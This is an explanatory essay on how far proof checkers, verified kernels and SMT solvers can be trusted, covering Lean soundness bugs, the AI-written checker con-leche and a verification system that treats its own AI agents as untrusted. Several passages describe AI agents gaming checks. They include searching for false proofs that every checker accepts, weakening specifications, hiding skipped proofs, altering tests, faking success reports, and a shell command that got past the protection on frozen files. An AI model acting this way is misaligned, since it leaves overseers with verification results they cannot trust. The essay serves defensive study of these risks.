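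The checkers are less varied than their number suggests. Sonanoda, for example, is a fork of nanoda (the Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*). The kernels in "lake check --paranoid" belong to about three families, because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Lean4lean and con-leche also depend on Lean's own compiler and runtime. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on that checker, acknowledges there are reasons not to write a truly independent verifier in Lean.

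Even a checker written from scratch may share a specification with the official kernel, because Lean has no complete written standard for what a kernel should accept. When the Arena opened, one of its tests showed that nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. Nobody can prove False this way, but in the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) preferred that the checkers agree, since there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". Bailey added the missing check within half an hour. The correction was sensible, but settling doubtful cases by looking at the official kernel is risky, because checkers will also copy its mistakes. The bug about propositions that the developers fixed in August may be an example, because nanoda accepted that false proof too.

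AI has made separate versions much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again. The Arena already lists checkers in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly. Writing a checker in a different language protects against compiler bugs but does little to prevent errors caused by misunderstanding Lean's logic. If one AI model writes several of the checkers, they may well share those errors.

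Testing can't easily show that two checkers are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Proof checkers have less extreme requirements but face the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten thousand false proofs pass both checkers, testers would have to run both on about 30,000 randomly chosen false proofs and find none that pass both. The Arena has 97 invalid proofs, and checker developers can study all of them in advance.

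### When the author searches

These probabilities apply to false proofs that arise by accident. Both checkers are public, so an author who wants a false proof accepted can privately test many candidates and submit only one that passes. If each candidate passes both checkers with probability 0.0001, independently of the others, the author has a 63% chance of finding one within 10,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 50,000.

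Blind guessing is also an inefficient way to attack. The official kernel ignored b, so whoever wrote the Collatz proof could fill it with anything nanoda would wrongly accept. According to Lean's release notes, this made it possible to combine the kernel bug with an unrelated bug in an external checker. An attacker who knows about such a hole needs only one bug in the second checker that can be combined with it, so that checker's average error rate hardly matters.

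An AI system trained to get proofs past both checkers may end up searching for false proofs that both accept, even if no one intends it. Adding more checkers makes false proofs that pass them all rarer, and it would help more if there were at least one checker the system couldn't test its proofs against.

Max and Thomas, the two engineers who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet $256 on whether this kind of proof will fool people too. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean users discussing it take at least 48 hours to find. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, expects more soundness bugs but thinks that exploits are brittle and look suspicious when examined in other ways. For example, the front end rejects the malformed Collatz declaration if someone writes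 it out as ordinary Lean source. He worries more about an exploit inside a proof too large to audit.

### What counts as a catch?

Paulson, who knew of no soundness error that an independent checker had caught after a kernel missed it, compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. When the breakdown comes, the spare car doesn't work either, and the strain of towing it caused the breakdown. (The strain refers to the complaint that such systems put too much into the kernel.)

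De Moura's counterexample is a 2022 bug in the arithmetic of Lean's kernel, which let the kernel accept a false proof that nanoda rejects. But nanoda almost certainly did not reveal that bug. In September 2023, a user on the Lean community's Zulip chat was still asking what stood in the way of converting nanoda to Lean 4 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023), and an external checker for Lean 4 was announced there in January 2024 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Nanoda's rejection of the 2022 proof was therefore a test after the fact. De Moura's other evidence is the bugs in Selsam's first batch, and those were not discovered through a disagreement between two checkers either.

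Paulson counts an error as a catch only if people learned about it because an independent checker rejected a proof that the kernel had accepted. De Moura also counts any false proof that the second checker would have rejected, no matter who found the bug or how. Paulson's standard measures how often a second checker has exposed an error in practice, and no such case is publicly known yet. But few people ran a second checker on their proofs before 2026, and honest authors rarely trigger kernel bugs, so there were few opportunities for a catch.

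De Moura's standard is more useful for someone who receives a proof from an untrusted AI system. Five of the summer's eight Lean bugs survived export, counting the memory bug. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped the known exploits of four and missed the fifth, which concerns propositions. The Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes an exploit that nanoda stops but several versions of the official kernel accepted.

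One miss in five is a tiny sample, and the people who found these bugs were mostly attacking the official kernel, not looking for proofs that both checkers would accept. If that miss rate is right, the last factor in the formula is 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the probability that both checkers accept a false proof is 0.002 instead of 0.0001. The second check would still cut the risk from accidental errors by 80%, which is a good result for a check that takes less computing time than the first. Running lean4lean as well would probably have stopped the fifth exploit.

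The recipient of an exported proof can also keep the file and check it again later with programs that did not exist when the author wrote the proof, an advantage that Paulson's comparison leaves out. An attacker who tests a false proof against every current checker still cannot test it against future ones. By 28 November, 31 of the Arena's 36 checkers rejected the Collatz exploit, and only one still accepted it.

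## Can the checker itself be proved correct?

Extra checkers make it harder for a false proof to be accepted, but testing can't show that they will reject the next false proof somebody constructs. A verified checker comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, it accepts no false statement. Lean's first verified checker, con-leche, appeared in October 2026. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, and Lean's official kernel, which had needed eight soundness fixes that summer, checked the proof. It is therefore reasonable to ask how much the verification adds.

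### What the theorem says

To verify a checker, we need a standard of truth that doesn't depend on it. Logicians usually use a model, which interprets every statement in terms of ordinary mathematical objects such as sets. The checker is sound if everything it accepts is true in the model.

In the usual model of Lean, each type stands for a set, and each object of that type stands for a member of the set. Breitner writes [e] for what an expression e stands for. The type of whole numbers stands for {0, 1, 2, …}, and [2 + 2] and [4] are the same member of it. Propositions are types too. A true proposition stands for {•}, whose single member represents a proof, and a false one stands for the empty set, ∅. Since neither set has more than one member, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, as Lean's logic requires. "For every x, P(x)" stands for {•} if [P(x)] is {•} for every x, and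 for ∅ otherwise.

The kernel's basic verdict is that e is an object of type t, written e : t. The theorem to prove is roughly this:

If the checker accepts e : t, then [e] ∈ [t].

A proof of False would have to be a member of [False], which is empty, so the checker can't accept one.

The proof assumes that everything the checker has accepted so far has a meaning in the model, then shows that the next step preserves this. It cannot be completed if the code omits a check that the proof needs. In the Collatz exploit, for example, the official kernel never checked the argument b. Anyone verifying that part of the kernel would have to show that b has a meaning in the model, and would find no code that establishes this. De Moura says that the verification of lean4lean, which had the same bug, would have exposed it this way.

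Carneiro divided the task into two theorems in a 2023 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive. The first is that everything the kernel accepts follows from Lean's type theory as written on paper. The second is that this theory has a model in set theory. Carneiro worried more about the first, because in "a big program there is a lot of room for trivial errors". The Collatz bug was such an error.

### What the proof has to assume

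By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* stresses that it therefore matters which background theory a consistency proof starts from. For example, it is easy to prove in ordinary set theory that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but this can't be proved from those axioms alone.

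ZFC, the list of axioms about sets that usually serves as the background theory for mathematics, is too weak to prove Lean consistent. SnO2WMaN (2025) reports in *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* that a member of the Formalized Formal Logic project completed a Lean proof in October 2025 that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC contained a contradiction, Lean could confirm it by computation, and since Lean also proves that ZFC contains none, Lean would be inconsistent. So if Lean is consistent, ZFC is too. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so if ZFC could prove Lean consistent, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

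Certifying a weaker version of Lean doesn't avoid the problem. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) removed all three of Lean's standard axioms, kept just two levels of its universe hierarchy above the propositions, and assumed only the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. Carneiro showed that this system still proves the consistency of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), though people had expected it to be much weaker than ZF.

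ZFC doesn't guarantee the very large sets needed to model Lean's universes. These sets come from inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the sets below them already satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. *Lean4Lean* states the resulting assumption, taken from Carneiro's thesis, that ZFC remains consistent when we add n inaccessible cardinals, for every whole number n. If this holds, Lean is consistent. Set theorists have studied these cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction. A reader who accepts Lean proofs already relies on a system of about this strength, so the assumption adds little new risk.

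Consistency alone would still be a weak guarantee, because a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but then it proves a false statement about whole numbers. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) rules out this kind of discrepancy between Lean and set theory by proving that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with the extra cardinals.

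### Earlier verified checkers

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to verify a version of its own kernel in 2006. He dealt with Gödel's theorem by writing two proofs. One covered a weaker logic, without the axiom of infinity. The other covered the full logic but used an extra axiom that supplies a larger set. Neither proof covered the rules for defining new constants and types, where Isabelle was later found to accept circular definitions.

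Ramana Kumar and colleagues added those rules, and their work led to Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022. They proved in HOL4 that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem applies to the machine code that the computer runs because Candle is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. HOL Light was a good place to start because its kernel has no built-in rules for data types or recursion.

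Rocq has those rules, which makes its kernel harder to verify. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, includes a type checker for a large part of Rocq's logic, written and verified in Rocq. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published the first version in 2020. They assume that the kernel's computations on well-typed terms always finish, rather than assuming a set theory, and this is strong enough to imply consistency. The published proof leaves out the module system and assumes the needed properties of the termination check for recursive functions without proving them. So it would not have caught the termination bug in Rocq, or the bug that hid unsafe settings from Print Assumptions.

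Lean's longest-running effort is Carneiro's lean4lean, which combines a usable checker with a formal account of Lean's type theory. The *Lean4Lean* paper reported correctness proofs for parts of the kernel. In August 2026 the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug. By October de Moura expected the whole verification to be done within a few months, and in December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, though nobody had published it. The result will matter even with con-leche available, because lean4lean follows the official C++ kernel so closely that a proof about it is much stronger evidence that the official algorithm is right than a proof about con-leche's algorithm.

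### How con-leche came about

Breitner didn't want to wait for lean4lean while people were finding new kernel bugs, and at first he tried to do without a proof about the whole program. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step it took, using a small built-in LCF-style proof system for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it would also have to prove [e] = [e′], and whenever it gave e the type t, it would have to prove [e] ∈ [t]. Breitner calls this a verifying checker. It would justify each proof it accepted, but would show nothing about the program in general.

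Set theory was also attractive because it makes it easier to justify the way Lean handles nested types, in which a type and its substitute are related by proved equalities. Lean has two kinds of equality, one that the kernel confirms by computation and one that users prove as a theorem, and only the first lets the kernel swap one expression for another freely. Set theory has just one kind, so if a = b, then b can replace a anywhere.

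After a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Constructing the set-theoretic statements took a lot of bookkeeping, and applying functions took extra work too. The checker can replace (fun x => b) a with b, putting a in place of x, if a lies in the function's domain. Lean's typing rules normally guarantee that it does, because the expression would otherwise have no type. But the checker had established only that the expression's value was in a certain set, which could be true even if a was outside the domain, so it had to work out the types again before each such step. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

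He abandoned the program but kept a tool that came out of it, lean-inductive-models, which he announced on 17 August. The tool can construct any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, and it proves the rules for the new type as ordinary theorems. This helps anyone verifying a checker, because inductive types are the hardest part.

Con-leche is verified in the usual sense, with one proof that covers every run. According to de Moura, Claude's Fable and Opus models wrote the program and the proof "under heavy supervision" by Breitner. The theorem is that every environment (a collection of definitions, axioms and theorems) that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The announcement came on 15 October, eleven weeks after Breitner's first experiment, whereas lean4lean had been under way for years. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche, among other checkers, on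 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The verified checker con-leche is also fast. In October it could check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, and it executed 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. By late November the Lean Kernel Arena, which converts instruction counts into processor time at a fixed rate, listed con-leche at 17 minutes for Mathlib, the official kernel at 34 minutes and lean4lean at 40.

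The consistency theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. A program that rejected everything would satisfy it too. In the Arena, con-leche gave no verdict on 6 of the 150 valid tests. One of them is cedar, apparently the Lean development for Amazon's access-control language of that name. The official kernel accepts cedar, but con-leche is no help to someone who needs it checked.

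The proof also needs maintenance because Lean's developers are simplifying the rules that kernels have to implement, and Breitner updates con-leche and its proof to match. Updating the proof can help catch a bad change early, since a new rule that allowed contradictions would have no valid consistency proof.

### An AI wrote the checker and its proof

If Claude had, by accident or on purpose, put an error into con-leche that lets it accept a proof of False, the consistency theorem would be false, assuming it is stated correctly. Claude could get a false theorem past the official kernel only by exploiting a soundness bug in that kernel, which an honest author is very unlikely to do by accident.

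A deliberate exploit is harder to dismiss, since AI models were already good at finding kernel bugs when Claude wrote the proof. But other people can recheck the proof. The Arena has a test called con-leche, which appears to be the checker's own development. In late November, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted it, including nanoda and lean4lean. Seven gave no verdict, and the two that rejected it also reject many other valid proofs. Con-leche itself accepted it too, which isn't evidence, because a broken checker might well approve the proof of its own correctness.

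The main advantage is that people have a single, published consistency proof to examine. Without a verified checker, every proof from an unknown author is another chance to exploit the official kernel. If con-leche checks the proof, its author can only exploit an error that con-leche already has, and con-leche can have such an error only if something is wrong with the consistency proof or with one of the things outside it. People can examine the consistency proof for years and recheck it with the repaired kernel whenever someone finds another kernel bug.

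This offers little assurance to someone who doubts Lean's logic. If Lean were inconsistent, it could prove any statement, including that con-leche is consistent. They would have to follow the mathematical argument instead of relying on the checked proof. Carneiro's thesis gives the underlying model, and the developers have published an outline of con-leche's proof.

Everyone else still has to know what was proved. If the theorem's definition of a model allowed [False] to have a member, the theorem could be true of a checker that accepts contradictions. It could also rest on an assumption that nothing satisfies, or describe a different function from the one the finished program calls. The kernel would accept all of these, because each is a valid theorem. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, especially when the same AI wrote both the statement and the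 proof, even if an expert supervised.

The consistency theorem also doesn't cover the parser. De Moura states the result for environments, which are structured data, but con-leche receives a text file that has to be parsed first. If the parser misread the statement of a theorem, con-leche could correctly approve a different statement from the one in the file. The consistency theorem would still hold, because the environment that reached the checker would have a model.

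### What the computer runs

The theorem describes con-leche's source code as Lean's logic interprets it, but the computer runs the output of Lean's compiler, which can behave differently. Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, came from such a difference in a function for cutting up strings. The kernel worked correctly and accepted the proof because the `native_decide` command had added the compiled code's result as an axiom.

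Con-leche should reject that file, since a contradictory environment has no model. But suppose con-leche processed names with a string function that had the same kind of defect. Its consistency proof would be valid and its list of axioms would look normal, yet the compiled program could behave differently from its source code. No proof checker would detect this, because no proof would contain an error. The problem would therefore be harder to spot than in the Fermat example, where the extra axiom revealed it. Trail of Bits recommends more work on lean4lean and other alternative kernels, but lean4lean depends on the same compiler. Runtime bugs have the same effect. The overflowing counter that Lean's developers fixed in August could corrupt a program's memory even if its source code had no errors.

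Breitner's answer is con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, also written by AI. The tool Charon extracts the content of a Rust program, and Aeneas turns it into Lean definitions that people or AI systems can reason about. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses the same tools to verify cryptographic code. The proof for con-ron shows that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm, so con-leche's consistency result applies to it too. Con-ron is also faster, and checks Mathlib in under 10 minutes in the Arena.

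De Moura argues that a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have a counterpart in Rust's, so a proof that passes both programs is well protected against such bugs. This seems right for most of them, including errors in Lean's library for large numbers. But the protection isn't complete. Both compilers normally use LLVM, a shared set of tools for producing machine code. The proof about con-ron is also about the Lean definitions that Charon and Aeneas produce from the Rust code, so users have to trust that the two match. And a mistake in the statement of the consistency theorem would affect both con-leche and con-ron.

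Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a more troubling version of the compiler problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He modified a C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the login program and added a secret password. He also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes. Thompson could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the existing compiler would still get a compromised compiler.

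A compiler could treat con-leche the same way, adding an instruction to accept any file that contains a certain name. The source code would look right, and the consistency theorem would be true of it. An attacker would have to get the compromised compiler onto other people's computers, which is much harder than sending them a bad proof. Accidental compiler bugs are a more realistic worry, but source-level proofs can't rule out the attack. If people also run con-ron, the attacker has to compromise a second compiler, or something that both compilers use.

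Rust doesn't end the chain either. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, points out that the Rust language specification is unfinished, so the compiler determines what a Rust program means, and that the compiler is itself written in Rust. Following the question far enough leads to machine code. The company suggests that in the long run people could use Lean to reason directly about assembly code, which corresponds closely to the instructions the processor executes. The Arena already lists con-agua, a checker written in x86-64 assembly that scores the same as con-leche and con-ron on valid and invalid proofs. A proof about such a program could leave the compiler out of the trusted base.

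Candle's developers have already done something similar by using the verified CakeML compiler to produce Candle's machine code. Their theorem applies to that code, so a compromised C compiler cannot alter the program after they have proved it correct. But they checked the theorem in HOL4, which itself relies on an ordinary compiler, and Candle runs on ordinary hardware. De Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler as well. Until then, con-leche's users have a proof about its source code and good practical reasons to trust the compiled program.

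## What changes when the verifier relies on an automated solver?

The checkers described so far all receive a complete proof, but many tools for verifying software never produce one. Examples include Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; F*, which researchers have used to build cryptographic libraries; and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. These tools translate the question of whether a program meets its specification into logical formulas and send them to an SMT solver, usually Z3. They accept the program if the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula. This saves a lot of work because the solver often finds the whole argument by itself, but users have to trust both the solver and the translation.

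### From a program to "unsatisfiable"

Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, explain Dafny with a short program that turns the number 1 into "true" and 0 into "false". If the input i is 1, the program returns true. Otherwise it asserts that i is 0 and returns false. The specification includes a precondition, which says that i is 0 or 1. To check the assertion, the verifier has the solver look for an input that meets the precondition, reaches the assertion and makes it false:

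(i = 0 or i = 1) and i ≠ 1 and i ≠ 0

No number satisfies this formula, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the assertion always holds. If the author had forgotten the precondition, the formula would be only "i ≠ 1 and i ≠ 0". The solver would find a solution such as i = 2, and Dafny would reject the program.

Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, and Boogie's tool constructs these formulas. Verus uses two intermediate languages.

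Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, show how Z3 arrives at its answer for a slightly harder formula:

x < 0 and y < 0 and (x + y > 0 or x · y < 0)

One part of the solver treats each comparison as a separate statement and looks for a combination of true and false that fits the "and"s and "or"s. Another part uses arithmetic to reject impossible combinations. Here x < 0 and y < 0 must both be true. The solver first tries x + y > 0, which is impossible because the sum of two negative numbers is negative. That leaves x · y < 0, which is also impossible because the product of two negative numbers is positive. No combination works, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

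When a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can supply values for the variables, which anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to check, and a mistake there is more dangerous because it can make the verifier accept an incorrect program. A wrong "satisfiable" wastes time by making the verifier reject a correct program.

Rephrasing the formula and running the solver again is not a reliable check. As Cebeci and colleagues note, renaming variables can change the solver's answer from "unsatisfiable" to "unknown". They investigated 11 formulas with this kind of instability and traced six cases to bugs in Z3. Those bugs kept Z3 from finding proofs but did not make it accept anything false.

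### How often solvers are wrong

People used to discover soundness bugs in SMT solvers mainly when another tool that used the solver went wrong. They reported fewer than 150 in Z3 between April 2015 and October 2019. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) reports 157 found in a single year with OpFuzz, a 212-line tool. OpFuzz replaces an operator in an existing formula with another of the same type, such as "=" with "<", and gives the result to both Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. If one solver returns "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", one of them has a bug.

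One of the resulting formulas was 2a/a = a/a = 1. No nonzero a satisfies it, because 2a/a would be 2. But the standard for SMT solvers allows division by zero to have any value, so a = 0 is a solution if 0/0 is 1. Z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable".

Other researchers had already tried different ways of generating formulas. Semantic fusion merges two formulas so that the right answer for the merged formula is known in advance. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reports that STORM, a tool that builds new formulas from fragments of old ones, found 29 critical bugs in seven solvers. More recently, *Once4All* (2025) used a language model to write programs that generate tests, and ran about ten million of the resulting tests.

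| Campaign | Soundness bugs in Z3 | Soundness bugs in CVC4 or cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic fusion (2020) | 25 | 5 |
| STORM (2020) | 21 | 0 |
| OpFuzz (2019–2020) | 157 | 27 |
| Once4All (2025) | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are far higher than Rocq's one soundness bug a year, but they overstate the danger to verifiers, because the researchers also count wrong "satisfiable" answers as soundness bugs. The drop since 2020 probably means that the solvers have improved. Most of the bugs *Once4All* found were crashes, and most of the bugs affected only the newest development versions. Still, the campaigns used different tools and ran for different lengths of time, and three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for over six years. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (Maltsis and Winterer, 2026) reports another 37 confirmed bugs of all kinds in Z3 and cvc5 from a six-month campaign, including a wrong "satisfiable"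 from Z3.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* shows that a small mistake can make a solver wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". TBTL found the bug while testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let people prove a fact about data without revealing the data. Such programs calculate with numbers that wrap around at a very large prime, and cvc5 has a shortcut for the binary numbers that often occur in them. If x and y are bits, each 0 or 1, then 2x + y is at most 3, so 2x + y = 4 has no solution. But cvc5 applied this reasoning before checking that x and y were bits. It therefore answered "unsatisfiable" to 2x + y = 4 even when x and y could be any numbers, although x = 0 and y = 4 is a solution. The developers fixed the bug by moving six lines of code, a change they merged on 27 February 2026. Until then, NAVe and any other verifier that used this part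 of cvc5 could have approved a flawed program.

### Errors in the translation

Even a perfect solver doesn't help if the verifier sends it the wrong formula. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) points out that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has a correctness proof, and that both have had soundness bugs.

Irfan and colleagues searched for such bugs by generating random Dafny programs without loops or recursion. They ran each program to see what it did, then added assertions they knew to be true or false. If Dafny accepts a false assertion, it has a soundness bug. After three months on 100 machines, they had 31 confirmed bugs, 11 of them in the verifier. Eight of these made Dafny reject correct programs. For example, it couldn't prove that the list [1] is not a prefix of the list [2].

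The other three verifier bugs were soundness bugs, but the two that the paper describes in detail look fairly harmless. In one, Dafny accepted a program that creates an array without giving its length, and the translated program failed with an error. The team found two of the three bugs while testing the compilers and one while formalising the language. The false assertions exposed none of them, which is mildly good news about the verifier, though verification gets hard with loops and recursion.

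Most of the remaining bugs were in the compilers that translate verified Dafny programs into other languages. One bug turned "is a superset of" into "is a subset of" in every target language. Comparing the translated programs with one another couldn't reveal it, because they were all wrong in the same way, but their behavior contradicted the verifier's result. Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues later found 24 more compiler bugs, described in *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*. Nine of these could produce a program that runs but behaves differently from the verified source code.

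Nezamabadi and colleagues show that these parts can have proofs too. They wrote a formula generator and a compiler for a subset of Dafny, and proved both correct in HOL4. The subset includes loops, arrays and method calls but lacks many features of the full language. They then proved the formulas generated for two small programs, so those results don't depend on an SMT solver.

*Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* offers more reassuring evidence about Alive2, a tool in everyday use. Alive2 uses Z3 to check whether an optimisation in the LLVM compiler preserves a function's behaviour. Regehr and Livinskii tried two methods to find out whether Alive2 ever accepts a wrong optimisation.

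In the first method, they generated a random function, changed it slightly, and ran both versions to confirm that they gave different results. Alive2 should then reject the change. The second method used Minotaur, a program that tries huge numbers of possible optimisations, most of them wrong, and uses Alive2 to select the correct ones. If Alive2 accepted a wrong one, it would end up in compiled software, whose own tests would have a good chance of exposing it. By September 2024 they had found almost no bugs, though Regehr suspected that some might remain in features that neither method exercised much.

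Such errors are rare in ordinary use, but as with proof assistants, that is weak evidence about how often they will arise when an AI agent is rewarded for every accepted program.

### Certificates

Users don't have to trust a solver that writes a certificate, because a small checker can confirm its reasoning without any searching. This works best for SAT solvers, which handle formulas with only true-or-false variables. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses:

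1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible combinations of values, so together they are unsatisfiable. A certificate in LRAT, a widely used format, proves this by adding two clauses:

| New clause | Hint |
|---|---|
| 5. x | 1, 2 |
| 6. the empty clause, which nothing satisfies | 5, 3, 4 |

To confirm clause 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true. This violates clause 2, which requires x to be true or y to be false, so x must be true. For clause 6, the checker starts from clause 5, which makes x true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 4 because it requires at least one of them to be false. Therefore, no values of x and y satisfy the original four clauses.

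The hints in an LRAT certificate list the clauses to use, in order. Certificates in the older DRAT format have no hints, so the checker has to search for the right clauses. LRAT checkers are simple enough that several now have correctness proofs, but the certificates can be enormous. Philipp tested some as large as 4.6 GB.

SMT solvers are harder to check because they reason about things like arithmetic and arrays as well as combining true-or-false statements. In the earlier formula about x and y, a certificate also has to justify the claim that x < 0, y < 0 and x + y > 0 can't all hold. It can do this by including a step that adds the first two inequalities, which gives x + y < 0. The claim about x · y needs a separate rule about the signs of products. Arrays, data types and fixed-width integers also need their own rules.

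Quantifiers add more work. To use a statement about every k, the solver substitutes particular values, and the certificate has to list them. To use a statement that some k exists, the solver makes up a name for that k, and the checker has to confirm that nothing else already uses the name. Solvers also simplify and rewrite a formula extensively before trying to solve it. The certificate has to justify those changes, or it might prove something about a different formula.

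The solver cvc5 can write certificates in a format called Alethe, but Carcara, which checks them, has no correctness proof. Another tool, lean-smt, turns cvc5's certificates into Lean proofs, and SMTCoq provides a verified checker inside Rocq. According to Philipp, the existing checkers either lack a correctness proof and skip some steps, or handle only part of what a solver does.

Even a complete, valid certificate can be about the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver for program verification, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. Given a file that asserts x = 1, withdraws that assertion, and then asserts x = 2, it returned "unsatisfiable". Its certificate correctly proved that x can't be both 1 and 2, and a verified checker accepted the certificate. The checker therefore has to read the original file instead of relying on the solver's version.

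### A system that treats its own AI agents as untrusted

Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had AI agents build a set of verified checkers for solver answers. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the specifications, proofs and code. A human reviewed only the specifications.

Under the threat model, any agent may make mistakes or try to obtain a passing verdict dishonestly. An agent might weaken a specification until it no longer constrains the program, hide a command that skips a proof, change the tests, exploit a bug in a checker, or report a success that never happened. Solvers may give wrong answers, and someone may have crafted a certificate to make the checker accept a false result. The threat model excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the machine that builds the software.

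For almost every certificate format, the agents wrote two checkers. Some agents wrote a specification in Isabelle, proved a checker correct against it, and generated a program from that checker. Others then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. On large SAT certificates, the Rust checker was as fast as the fastest unverified checker, and faster with eight threads.

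The specifications were frozen after review. A program that intercepts the agents' actions blocks changes to the frozen files, so an agent can't make its proof easier by changing what it has to prove. An agent can report, with evidence, that a specification is unworkable. Freezing only protects a specification from later changes, and Philipp stresses that people can freeze a wrong one.

Each program comes with a trust manifest, which lists everything in the program that no proof covers and gives a reason for each item. These items include assumptions, skipped proofs, the parsers that read input files, and the code that prints the verdict. A hygiene tool searches the code for skipped proofs and reports an error for any that the manifest doesn't list. A reader of the manifest has much less to examine than the whole development. The specifications and their copies come to about 5,100 lines,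 compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote for the project.

Verifying the Rust checkers with Verus looks circular, because Verus relies on Z3. The agents therefore modified Z3 to write certificates, then checked every answer Verus had used to verify the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. All 3,726 passed. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and a separate verified program in Isabelle handled the other 16, which involved fixed-width integers. This removes the circularity, because the Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus or Z3. Checking took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the programs. It is less clear how well the method would work on other people's code, since about 95% of the formulas came from the checkers and the examples were also Philipp's own.

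The system also covers answer-set programming, in which a user writes rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that fit them. Security researchers use it to search for attacks on protocols, where a result of "no attack exists" is as hard to inspect as "unsatisfiable". The agents modified the solver clingo to write certificates, and both checkers accepted 15,662 of them. In 31 further runs, clingo produced no valid certificate.

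### What the checks found

The verified checkers made it easier to find bugs in other people's tools, including three unverified proof checkers. One accepted a contradiction with no hints as proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. Another read 010 as 8, following an old programming convention, and so found a contradiction that wasn't there.

Solvers also gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. In its default settings, Z3 gave one for a set B that contains 0, is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four elements when combined with itself, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is the solution. The answer-set solver clasp reported no solution for a program that has two, and in another case it reported a wrong optimum. Two solvers for fixed-width integers also gave wrong answers. Philipp told the maintainers of Z3 and clasp on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the clasp maintainers had fixed both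 bugs and the Z3 maintainers had fixed two of three.

The system had its own serious gap, because a certificate shows that a formula is unsatisfiable but not that Verus sent the right formula. The agents therefore wrote another program to recompute the last step of Verus's translation and compare the results. Its specification went through six reviews, and four found errors. In the fourth, a reviewing agent constructed a false formula that passed every check, because two parsers split the same text into words differently. The agents' own tests had all passed in every round.

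### Six leaks in the process

Philipp then attacked the system deliberately. An attempt to use AI agents as attackers ended when their safety guardrails stopped them, so most of the test used a fixed list of planted defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The leaks were all in the ordinary software and procedures around them:

- The protection of frozen specifications covered the agents' editing tools, but a simple shell command could still change the files.
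- The hygiene tool overlooked an assumption of "false" in a file with an unusual extension.
- It also overlooked a command to skip a proof when the command was split across two lines.
- Nothing detected tests that could never fail, such as one that compares a file with itself.
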